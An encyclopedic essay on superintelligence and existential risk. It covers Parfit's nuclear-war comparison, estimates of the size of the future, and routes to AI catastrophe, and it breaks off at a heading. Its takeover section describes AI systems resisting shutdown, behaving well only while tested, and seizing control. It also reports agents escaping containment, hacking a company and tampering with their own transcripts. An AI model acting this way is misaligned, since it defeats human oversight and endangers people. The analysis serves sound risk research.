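# Superintelligence, Existential Risk and the Value of Surviving This Century

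## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, or group of systems, that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Many philosophers and AI researchers argue that it could end humanity's future or make that future vastly larger and better. If they are right, getting safely through the coming decades has enormous value. They conclude that reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, should come before most other causes.

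The moral core of the argument owes nothing to AI. It comes from a page or so about nuclear war, where the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Nobody disputes that a war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, or that a war that kills everyone is worse still. People disagree about which difference is greater. Parfit held that the difference between 99% and 100% is "very much greater", but he thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Measured by deaths alone, they are right. In a world of eight billion, that war kills 7.92 billion people, and killing the rest adds 80 million.

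His reason is that nearly all of civilised history may still lie ahead, and a war with no survivors would prevent that future. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Parfit scaled this possible history down to a single day, in which everything so far fills a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds, if civilisation is 5,000 years old and has a billion years to go).

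Parfit expected both utilitarians and non-utilitarians to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who care about the sum of happiness, would regret the happiness that never comes about. Other people see little value in a mere sum and care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and for them the highest achievements would come in future centuries. Parfit's argument does depend on the 80 million survivors recovering, which he left unsaid. In the blog post *High Risk, Low Reward*, David Thorstad retells the comparison and adds that survivors could, and probably would, rebuild civilisation. If they never did, the 99% war would be nearly as bad as the 100% war, and most of the difference in badness that Parfit saw between them would disappear.

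### The premises

Put superintelligence where Parfit had the bomb, and the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The future could be enormous if nothing cuts it short. See *How large the future could be*.
2. Superintelligence may arrive within decades. See *How superintelligence could end that future, and how likely that is*.
3. Superintelligence could destroy that future or secure it. See the same part on destruction, and *Whether superintelligence would make the survivors safe* on security.
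4. What people do now changes the odds. See *What a reduction in risk this century is worth*.
5. Unlived lives count: it is a loss if happy people never come to exist. See *Whether unlived lives and small probabilities should count*.
6. Expected value should guide choice, even where the probabilities are small and the stakes huge. See the same part.

Therefore, reducing existential risk has priority over most other causes.

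The argument depends on some of these premises more than others. Someone who rejects premises 2 and 3 could still reach the conclusion by citing nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and would lose only the focus on AI. Premise 4 is harder to do without, since a danger that nobody can affect gives nobody a reason to act. Premise 1 makes premise 4 easier to satisfy, because a larger future makes smaller changes in the odds worthwhile. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even a tiny reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe could plausibly have very high expected value. Thorstad calls the strong form of this idea the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomically large value.

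The list leaves out the assumption that the future in question would be good. Bostrom (2003) openly assumes that the lives humanity could go on to create would be worth living, and calls this a weak assumption because most people already think ordinary lives today are worth living.

Someone who accepts every premise still faces practical questions. *Whether to build superintelligence sooner or later* covers how fast to build it. *Whether survival or the quality of the future matters more* discusses whether survival is the right goal, and *How the argument is used to set priorities* covers decisions about money and careers.

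### The terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the most gifted people in nearly all fields, among them social skills, scientific creativity and general wisdom. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

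The EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, distinguishes quality, speed and collective superintelligence. Many AI systems working together could therefore qualify as superintelligence if the group outperforms any human in every area. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. This is a lower standard than superintelligence, and most writers expect AGI to come first. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its makers or humanity intend.

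The term "existential catastrophe" needs a more careful definition. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Because the harm has to be permanent, Bostrom counted even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from it.

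Whether something counts as an existential risk depends on what people have reason to believe at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, given what people knew then. Nearly all the probabilities in this debate are likewise degrees of belief about events that have never happened.

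Extinction is the plainest existential catastrophe, but Greaves lists three that leave people alive:

- A nuclear war or a pandemic shrinks humanity to a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns.
- A totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, and most people from then on live badly.
- Extreme climate change permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

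The first of these is Parfit's second outcome without the recovery.

Greaves also specifies that the concern is premature extinction, since humanity will die out at some point, if only because the universe will run down. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is not a catastrophe in itself. If our descendants evolve into another species, or if intelligent and sentient machines take our place, the future may keep its value. She allows that even non-sentient AI could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe, if it went on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives went well. An AI takeover is therefore distinct from an existential catastrophe, even if it would very probably lead to one.

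Greaves's working definition counts any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. A world dictatorship that looks permanent might fall after fifty years, so nobody living under it could be certain how much of the future had been lost. She therefore leans towards measuring the loss in *expected* value, as it appears when the event happens.

The benchmark works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, and Greaves grants that this is controversial. Some philosophers give so much priority to preventing suffering that, on their views, extinction may not be bad. Others point to the harm that humans do to animals. Antinatalists go furthest. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes them as holding that extinction would be better even if the people who would otherwise have lived would have been happy and made nobody else worse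 off.

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as saving ten lives for certain.

What to enter as the value is a moral question, and two answers matter most here. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains in sum, whoever enjoys it and whenever. A happy life half a million years from now counts as much as a happy life today, and adding a happy person is a gain in the same way as making an existing person happier. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how people fare who exist, or who will exist anyway. Creating extra happy people is not in itself a gain. (Versions differ on whom they include. As Thornley explains, what we owe people on such views can depend on whether they exist now, or exist in fact, or would exist whatever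 we did.)

The two views judge Parfit's war very differently. On the total view, the last 80 million deaths are by far the worst part, because they also prevent the existence of everyone who might have descended from those people. A person-affecting theorist considers those deaths terrible, but will probably agree with most people that the first 7.92 billion are the greater loss. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on such a view, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse.

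### How the argument developed

In the chapter where he made this comparison, Parfit admitted that he had failed to find "Theory X", the account of beneficence that would tell us how to weigh people whose existence depends on our choices. The comparison still led many effective altruists to work on extinction risk, according to the EA Forum's *Derek Parfit*.

Bostrom brought AI into the argument. His 1998 paper made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. His 2002 paper named and defined existential risks and sorted them into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (human life goes on, but never develops into anything greater), "shrieks" (it does develop, but into a narrow and disappointing version of what was possible) and "whimpers" (an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things we value). The bangs include "badly programmed superintelligence".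 His example is a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put this one fourth, behind nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

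Bostrom's 2003 paper estimates how many lives humanity could support if it settled other stars, and the figures are huge. He concluded that a utilitarian should accept a long delay in settlement for a small gain in safety. Delay wastes resources, but realistic delays last years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. He added that the same reasoning holds for many other theories of value, as long as a significant part of what counts as valuable under them adds up across people and does not fade too quickly with time. In 2013, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* refined his definition of existential risk and defended "maxipok", his rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

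In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), AI moved from one entry on a list of risks to the centre of the argument. The book is about how to survive an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in machine intelligence. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, judged the book by far the best work on the subject to date. On his reading, Bostrom argues that catastrophe is the likely default if people build a superintelligent system without great care, and that controlling it is hard enough to justify research decades ahead.

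Brundage also collected early doubts. The economist Robin Hanson saw no single place to improve intelligence, and so no way for one project to race ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds it up. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might run into the same wall of complexity as human minds. These doubts are about how fast or how far machine intelligence would grow, not how dangerous a superintelligence would be once built.

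Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the case to a wide readership and put the total risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Greaves and William MacAskill then stated the general principle behind the case. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Their *strong* longtermism goes further and holds that, in the most important choices people face today, effects on the far future matter most. The argument then no longer depended on any particular threat, and existential risk became the leading example of a way to affect the far future.

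### A toy calculation

Suppose that the future beyond this century, if humanity reaches it, is worth 1,000 times as much as the present century, and that an existential catastrophe would leave none of it. Now suppose that some policy cuts the risk of such a catastrophe this century by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. Its expected value is

0.01 × 1,000 = 10 present centuries,

or as much as everything good in a thousand years of life on today's scale. Even a cut of a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth a full year of the whole world's well-being. Few other policies could compete with that.

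The rest of the text examines each number in this sum, and the 1,000 is harder to justify than it looks. In *High risk, low reward*, the full paper behind his blog post, Thorstad calculates what the world is worth if every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. At a risk of 0.1% per century, it is worth nearly 1,000 centuries. At 20%, it is worth four, and the same one-point cut in risk is worth a few hundredths of a century. But nobody can cut a 0.1% risk by a whole percentage point. Using both the 1,000 and the one-point cut therefore requires assuming that this century is far more dangerous than the centuries after it.

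## How large the future could be

About 100 billion people have lived so far. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, expects at least 100 trillion more even if humanity never leaves Earth. The highest estimates of how many future lives are possible reach 10⁵⁸, a 1 followed by 58 zeros. Most of the gap between these figures depends on whether humanity settles space and whether minds can run on computers.

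### Bostrom's estimate

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom worked out how many minds a technologically mature civilisation could run in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. A planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and running on the light of one star, could perform 10⁴² operations per second.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer. Simulating its surroundings would add little.
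4. One star could therefore run 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster 10¹³ × 10²⁵ = 10³⁸ minds at a time.

If a life lasts a century, that makes 10³⁸ lives per century. Bostrom presented the number as a loss: each century that passes before settlement costs 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. (*Whether to build superintelligence sooner or later* discusses that cost.)

Stars emit enough energy for step 2, even though it looks the most fanciful. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Divided among 10²⁵ minds, that is 38 watts each, and a human brain runs on about 20. The computers would not have to be more efficient than the brain, but they would have to capture nearly all of a star's light, and someone would have to build them around ten trillion stars.

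Bostrom also gave an estimate that doesn't rely on computers. If an average star can support 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than live on Earth now, the supercluster can hold 10²³ people at a time. That is 15 orders of magnitude fewer than his estimate with computers, but still ten trillion times the present population.

### Later estimates

Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a much smaller figure that doesn't depend on new technology. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people will live. His largest figure comes from *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that the discussion site LessWrong has reposted. This figure is 20 orders of magnitude larger than the 2003 one because he counted every star that fast probes could reach, added up lives over the stars' whole lifetimes, and assumed computers close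 to the physical limit of efficiency.

Those are estimates of how many people *could* live. Newberry and *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) instead estimate the *expected* number. The table lists possible futures first and expected totals last.

| Source | Future | Main assumptions | Lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newberry | Earth | 11 billion lives per century for a million years | 10¹⁴ |
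| Bostrom (2013) | Earth | A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Newberry | Earth, digital | 1% of Earth's sunlight runs minds for a million years | 10¹⁸ |
| Newberry | Solar System | Earth's population scaled up to the Sun's full output, for 2.5 billion years | 10²⁷ |
| Newberry | Solar System, digital | 1% of the Sun's output, at 20 watts per mind | 10³⁰ |
| Newberry | Milky Way | The Solar System's population times 10¹¹ stars, for 2.5 trillion years | 10³⁶ as published, 10⁴¹ when corrected |
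| Newberry | Milky Way, digital | As above, with digital minds | 10⁴⁵ |
| Bostrom (2014) | Reachable universe | One star in ten has a planet with a billion people for a billion years | 10³⁵ |
| Bostrom (2014) | Reachable universe, digital | Computer copies of human brains, each living 100 subjective years | 10⁵⁸ |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Expected, "restricted" | No space settlement and no digital minds | 10¹⁴ |
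| Greaves and MacAskill | Expected, "low" | A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System | 10¹⁸ |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Expected, "main" | Their minimum for any reasonable estimate | 10²⁴ |

The table corrects an error in Newberry's draft. He put the Solar System's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁹ people and said he multiplied it by the number of stars in the Milky Way. That gives 2 × 10³⁰, but his draft has 10²⁵, and Greaves and MacAskill copied that figure. The error makes the future look too small, so it doesn't weaken their argument.

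The two estimates of biological lives across many stars differ mainly in where people would live. Bostrom put them on planets, while Newberry assumed that they would build habitats in open space and that sunlight would be the only limit. Greaves and MacAskill mention that the Milky Way has at least 250 million rocky planets in the zone where water can stay liquid, each able to support trillions of lives. That comes to more than 10²⁰ lives, far fewer than 10⁴¹.

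The figures that assume humanity stays on Earth are the least speculative. Newberry's million years is roughly how long a mammal species lasts, and it leaves out both the dangers that people create and the protection they might build. He argues that these omissions do not cancel out, because human-made dangers can at worst reduce the million years to zero, while good protection could extend it to a billion. Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls it extremely conservative to assume that civilisation ends when the Sun makes the Earth too hot, and even that allows some 500 million years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper points out that even a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years, with ten billion lives per century, is enough for 10¹⁴ expected lives.

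### What superintelligence adds

Physics sets the upper limits in the table, and a civilisation without superintelligence might approach them eventually. Superintelligence would make the larger futures more likely and bring them about sooner.

Nobody can yet build a machine that copies itself from raw rock, or a computer the size of a planet. A superintelligence that outperforms the best human researchers could shorten the wait for such technology from millennia to decades or less. It could also run the probes sent to other galaxies. Each probe would have to find an asteroid, mine it and build a factory on its own, because instructions from home would take millions of years to arrive.

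Digital minds affect the estimates more than anything else. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such minds would survive long journeys more easily than bodies do, and that far more of them could live around one star because they tolerate more environments and turn energy into conscious life more efficiently. They might also live much longer than we do, but that would not change the totals, which are measured in units of about a century of life. A mind running for 10,000 years is equivalent to a hundred lives.

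None of this guarantees that the people of the future will be our descendants, or that their lives will go well. Greaves and MacAskill expect that an AI system that seized power might also settle other star systems, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources.

### Reaching other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send a self-copying machine to every reachable galaxy. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task.

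The energy comes from solar collectors made from Mercury's material. Machines set up one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet and use the power to mine it and launch the material into orbit around the Sun. There it becomes more solar collectors, which beam power back and speed up the mining. Each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Because the growth is exponential, the machines dismantle the whole planet in 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four.

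The payload is tiny. Armstrong and Sandberg settled on 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing one gram can already build a large structure that makes more acorns. Launchers fixed in space fire the probes, which need fuel only to slow down at the other end. The choice of rocket determines how fast a probe can travel and still stop:

| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
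|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The times are based on collectors that turn a third of the Sun's output into usable power, with all of it going to the launches. If the payload weighed 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the same launches would take about 940 to 11,400 years. On arrival, each machine would build its own collectors and send copies of itself to the other stars in its galaxy, so two or three generations would reach nearly every star.

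The speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit how far people can reach. Distant galaxies are receding at an accelerating rate, and beyond a certain distance nothing sent from here can ever catch up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the part that people can still influence the "affectable universe". It contains about 20 billion galaxies, around 5% of those we can see, with at least 10²¹ stars in total. Unless current physics is wrong, better technology will not move that boundary, so it caps every estimate in the first table.

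### How small a future the argument needs

Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on existential risk with nets that protect people from malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They also estimate how much $100 reduces the probability of catastrophe from three sources. Dividing the first number by the second gives the smallest future for which reducing the risk does more good than the nets:

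- AI: 25 billion lives.
- Pandemics: about 10¹⁴ lives.
- Asteroids: about 10¹⁷ lives.

The AI figure is so low because they judge that spending a billion dollars would cut the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. They admit that no hard evidence supports such judgements, which are discussed further in *What a reduction in risk this century is worth*. On their numbers, the case for working on AI needs humanity to last little more than two centuries, with eleven billion people per century. The case for tracking asteroids depends far more on the astronomical figures.

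Armstrong and Sandberg name intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points of their plan. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and allow 40. But the number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to 31¹⁰, or nearly 10¹⁵ probes for a single galaxy. If other galaxies were out of reach, the estimated size of the future would shrink by up to ten orders of magnitude, which would hardly affect the argument.

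The result would change if nobody ever left Earth, because the future would contain only 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ lives, more than 40 orders of magnitude below Bostrom's maximum. At 10¹⁴, AI still passes the test easily, but pandemics narrowly fail and asteroids fail by a factor of almost a thousand.

Only someone who is certain that settlement is impossible can make the whole cut. Being 99% sure lowers the estimate by only two orders of magnitude, because the remaining 1% is still multiplied by an enormous number. Greaves and MacAskill say that near-certainty would be overconfident, since nobody knows of a scientific obstacle. Newberry considered a very sceptical reader who gives settlement of the Solar System a one in 10,000 chance, rules out going further and expects almost no digital minds. He reports 10²⁸ expected lives for this reader, but the inputs he lists multiply to about 10²³. The lower figure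 is just under Greaves and MacAskill's minimum, and is enough for all three causes.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because Armstrong and Sandberg themselves say that judging whether anyone could ever build a machine is much harder than showing that it is compatible with physics. Whether we put the probability at 1% or 0.0001%, we are guessing, and the answer depends on that guess. *Whether unlived lives and small probabilities should count* discusses whether such numbers should guide anyone's decisions.

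People might also be able to settle space but not want to. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that only one group has to be willing. Some people want to spread life for its own sake, others would leave to escape a government they hate, and a government might go first to stop them. This argument assumes that many groups have the means to go. But Armstrong and Sandberg also imagine a dominant power that fills the universe with "police probes" and leaves it otherwise unused. If superintelligence let one power lock in its preferences, the number of future lives would depend on what that power wanted. Compared with certain settlement, a 10% chance that somebody settles space cuts the expected number of future lives by a factor of ten, and a zero chance limits it to the lives Earth can support.

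### Whether anyone else is there

Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ assumes that no other civilisation is using the stars. Armstrong and Sandberg offer an argument for this assumption. If intergalactic travel is as easy as they think, a civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of 2.5 million galaxies. With faster probes and an earlier start, the number rises to 388 million. We see no sign that any civilisation has arrived. Either technological civilisations are extremely rare, or they hide, or they die before they launch, which would be a reason to worry about our own survival.

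The last possibility would also lower our own chance of launching probes. Armstrong and Sandberg think it unlikely, because the disaster would have to strike every civilisation before it sent out probes, and a civilisation may be able to send them only a few decades after it acquires dangerous technology.

Other civilisations could still appear. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, an EA Forum post, relies on a model in which advanced life appears late in the history of the universe and then nearly everywhere at once. Humanity would be among the first 1% of civilisations to arise. That would explain why we see no aliens and give us a head start, but we would still have to share the universe. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bostrom's passage suggests dividing the total by 1,000 to allow for this, but that number is a guess. Even if aliens took everything outside the Milky Way,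 the total would fall by about ten orders of magnitude and the argument would still hold. On the total view, some of that might not count as a loss, because the aliens could be living good lives there.

The Doomsday Argument, which Newberry credits to Brandon Carter, implies a far smaller future on purely statistical grounds. It treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, which gives a 90% chance that we are not among the first tenth. Since 100 billion people have already been born, the total would probably stay below a trillion, which is at least 100 times smaller than the smallest figure in the table.

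Newberry gives three replies to the Doomsday Argument. First, some philosophers hold that our existence is itself evidence for a large population, because more people means more chances to be one of them, and that this exactly cancels the argument's effect. Second, the argument is only a starting point, which other evidence can outweigh. Third, it implies an infinite *expected* population, because it leaves small probabilities of extremely large populations. The third reply will persuade only those willing to base their conclusion on such small probabilities. Even without that reply, the argument gives an even chance of at least another 100 billion births, which is enough for Greaves and MacAskill's AI figure.

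### Whether digital minds count

The largest estimates all depend on computers having experiences. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* states the underlying assumption that what matters morally about a brain, including consciousness, depends on how its parts function together and not on what they are made of. Greaves and MacAskill say that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind support this assumption. It is still a philosophical theory, and nobody has a test that would confirm it for a machine.

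Excluding digital minds lowers Bostrom's 2003 estimate by 15 orders of magnitude and his 2014 estimate by 23. It lowers Newberry's figure for the Solar System by only three, because he assumes that biological people would use the Sun's full output and digital minds only 1% of it. All the reduced figures are still far larger than the argument needs. Doubt about digital minds matters more when combined with doubts about settlement, because travel between stars is much harder for bodies than for software.

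Another LessWrong commenter describes a different problem that conscious machines would raise. Digital minds might be nearly immortal, easy to copy and capable of much stronger feelings than ours, or they might form swarms in which no individual has a clear identity. A count in human lives could then be too high or too low. Newberry assumes that a "human-life-equivalent" will remain a meaningful unit over cosmic time.

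### Numbers and value

All these figures describe how many people there would be room for, and people do not always fill the room they have. Richer societies tend to have fewer children, and Greaves and MacAskill mention the conjecture that world population could decline indefinitely after about 2100. A steady population of one billion instead of ten would remove one order of magnitude. (Thorstad's objection about population growth comes up in *What a reduction in risk this century is worth*.)

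Dropping the assumption that twice as many lives are worth twice as much reduces the estimate by more. *Whether unlived lives and small probabilities should count* discusses whether extra lives are worth anything, but someone who thinks they are might still expect diminishing returns, for example because the trillionth civilisation adds little variety. Suppose that value rises with the square root of the number of lives. A future of 10⁵⁸ lives is then worth 10²¹ times as much as one of 10¹⁶, instead of 10⁴² times. If value rises with the logarithm, the larger future is worth less than four times as much, and settling space hardly matters. The whole future would then be worth about six times as much as the ten billion lives of a single generation. Reducing the risk of losing it by a percentage point would still be well worth doing, but reducing it by a billionth of a point would not.

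## How superintelligence could end that future, and how likely that is

Researchers describe four main routes from advanced AI to existential catastrophe. AI systems could take control against their makers' wishes, or a small group of people could use obedient systems to take control. AI could also make wars and epidemics far deadlier. Finally, people could gradually hand over their influence to AI until they can't get it back. Some of these routes end in extinction, while others leave most people alive but no longer in control of the world.

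### AI systems that take control

Nobody writes a goal into a modern AI system. Developers train a large network by strengthening whatever internal patterns lead to high-scoring outputs, and they cannot reliably tell from the result what the system will pursue in a new situation. The case for expecting a misaligned superintelligence to take over has five steps:

1. Training yields a system whose goals fit its makers' intentions during training but diverge from them elsewhere.
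2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown. A capable system therefore has a reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off.
3. If the system can recognise a test, it has a reason to behave well until bad behaviour would succeed.
4. It gains control of so many computers, factories and people that nobody can stop it.
5. Humanity loses control permanently. People may die because they threaten the system's plans, or because it puts the land and energy they need to another use.

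The last step doesn't have to end in extinction. A system might keep some people alive because they are useful, or because it cares about them a little. But if the survivors had no power, humanity would still have lost nearly everything it could have become.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) attached probabilities to a similar chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered the period up to 2070, and each number assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

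- People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks: 65%.
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive-looking systems that do: 40%.
- Some systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage: 65%.
- They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity: 40%.
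- This amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%. Someone who gives every step a 90% probability gets 53%. Multiplying probabilities across many steps can make almost any outcome look improbable, and this chain covers only one path to disaster.

The middle steps are no longer purely hypothetical. In 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on tests of hacking skill, supposedly in isolation from one another. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident shows that agents can get past containment and try to cover their tracks. It is weaker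 evidence about their goals, because they were working on a test OpenAI had given them.

It is harder to see how software could kill eight billion people. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, the forecaster Thomas Larsen suggests that a superintelligent system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it might use an automated laboratory instead. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that a design for a virus would be enough. The parts have to come together in the right order and at the right temperature, and he thinks failure is more likely.

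Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes the more basic objection that nobody can prove or disprove such claims. Those who expect a takeover often answer by comparing it to chess, where an amateur playing a top program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But a chess program can get all its practice inside a computer, and nobody knows how much biology even a superintelligence could work out without slow experiments.

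### People who use AI to take control

Dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak plans and workers can strike. AI could remove that dependence. A company, agency or faction that acquired far more capable systems than anyone else, perhaps in secret, could use them to break into its rivals' networks and win over key decision-makers. It could then replace the people who might have refused its orders with machines that would obey. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no actor can plan and act far better than the others.

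Alignment research offers little protection against a person who uses AI to seize power, since that person wants AI that obeys. Better methods of controlling AI would make a machine takeover less likely but could make a human one easier. It would help if several competing groups had similar systems, and Chan and colleagues mention that the spread of AI capabilities could preserve checks on power.

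This route is more likely to end in a lasting loss of potential than in extinction, because rulers generally want to stay alive and have someone to rule. (*Whether superintelligence would make the survivors safe* discusses how AI might make such a regime permanent.)

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and concentration of power was among the concerns they heard most often. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030. Only part of that 25% could count towards existential risk, because many countries have recovered from authoritarian rule.

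### Weapons and war

AI could help a state or a terrorist group design a pathogen it could not have designed alone. It could also speed up the search for vaccines, but Chan and colleagues point to an imbalance. A virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

A government could also start a war because it fears that a rival will soon turn a small lead in AI into a decisive military advantage. If both countries have nuclear weapons, the war could become the one Parfit imagined.

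Neither kind of disaster requires superintelligence, and neither is likely to kill everyone. To kill everyone, a pathogen would have to reach every island, submarine and research station. More probably, a huge number of people would die and humanity would then recover, which falls short of an existential catastrophe.

Surveys of AI risk often blur this difference. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures. But a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths (about one person in 8,000 worldwide) or $100 billion in losses.

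### A gradual loss of influence

In the fourth route, people lose influence gradually, without a coup or a sudden jump in what AI can do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people keep their influence over the economy, the state and culture partly because those systems need them. That need can shrink through decisions that can each look sensible to whoever makes them. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do. Governments then rely less on people's taxes and labour, and have less reason to serve them. Voters find it harder to demand protection from companies that by then provide most of the state's income.

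This could leave people comfortable but powerless. It could also lead to extinction, if people eventually cannot afford food and land that AI-run businesses want for something else.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios, which it says all assume that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. That combination needs explaining, because building AI takes power stations, chip factories and investors who trust the courts, so a general breakdown of institutions would slow AI too. The scenario is more plausible if institutions keep working well but stop serving people. Even then, voters and owners would have years to notice the trend and use their remaining influence.

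### What is lost if AI systems outlive humanity

Since Bostrom's definition covers any intelligent life that began on Earth, the size of the loss would depend on whether our AI successors were conscious and what they valued.

Some people think the loss could be small. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), welcomed intelligent machines as our descendants. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that people should accept succession by AI and prepare for it. The total view gives this position some support, because it values a happy digital mind as much as a happy human one. A human-run future also might not go well, given how people treat animals.

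Others expect that almost everything of value would disappear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that what we care about has many parts, and that a future missing just one of them could be worthless. For example, a mind that valued happiness but not variety might repeat a single pleasant experience forever. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warns of a society full of technological marvels but with nobody conscious, which he likens to a Disneyland without children. If AI systems killed eight billion people to get their way, that would also be evidence that they give little weight to the interests of others.

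Let *v* be the value of the successors' future as a share of the value of the future humanity would otherwise have had. The loss from a takeover is then 1 − *v*. Suppose the successors have a 30% chance of being conscious, and their future would be worth half as much as ours if they are and nothing if they are not. Then *v* = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the takeover destroys 85% of the expected value. With a much more hopeful *v* of 0.5, it would still destroy half, and the difference matters little beside estimates of the future that differ by 40 orders of magnitude. If the successors created vast numbers of suffering minds, *v* would be negative and the outcome would be worse than an empty universe.

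On a person-affecting view, *v* does not enter the calculation, because happy machines do nothing for the people whom the takeover kills.

### When superintelligence might arrive

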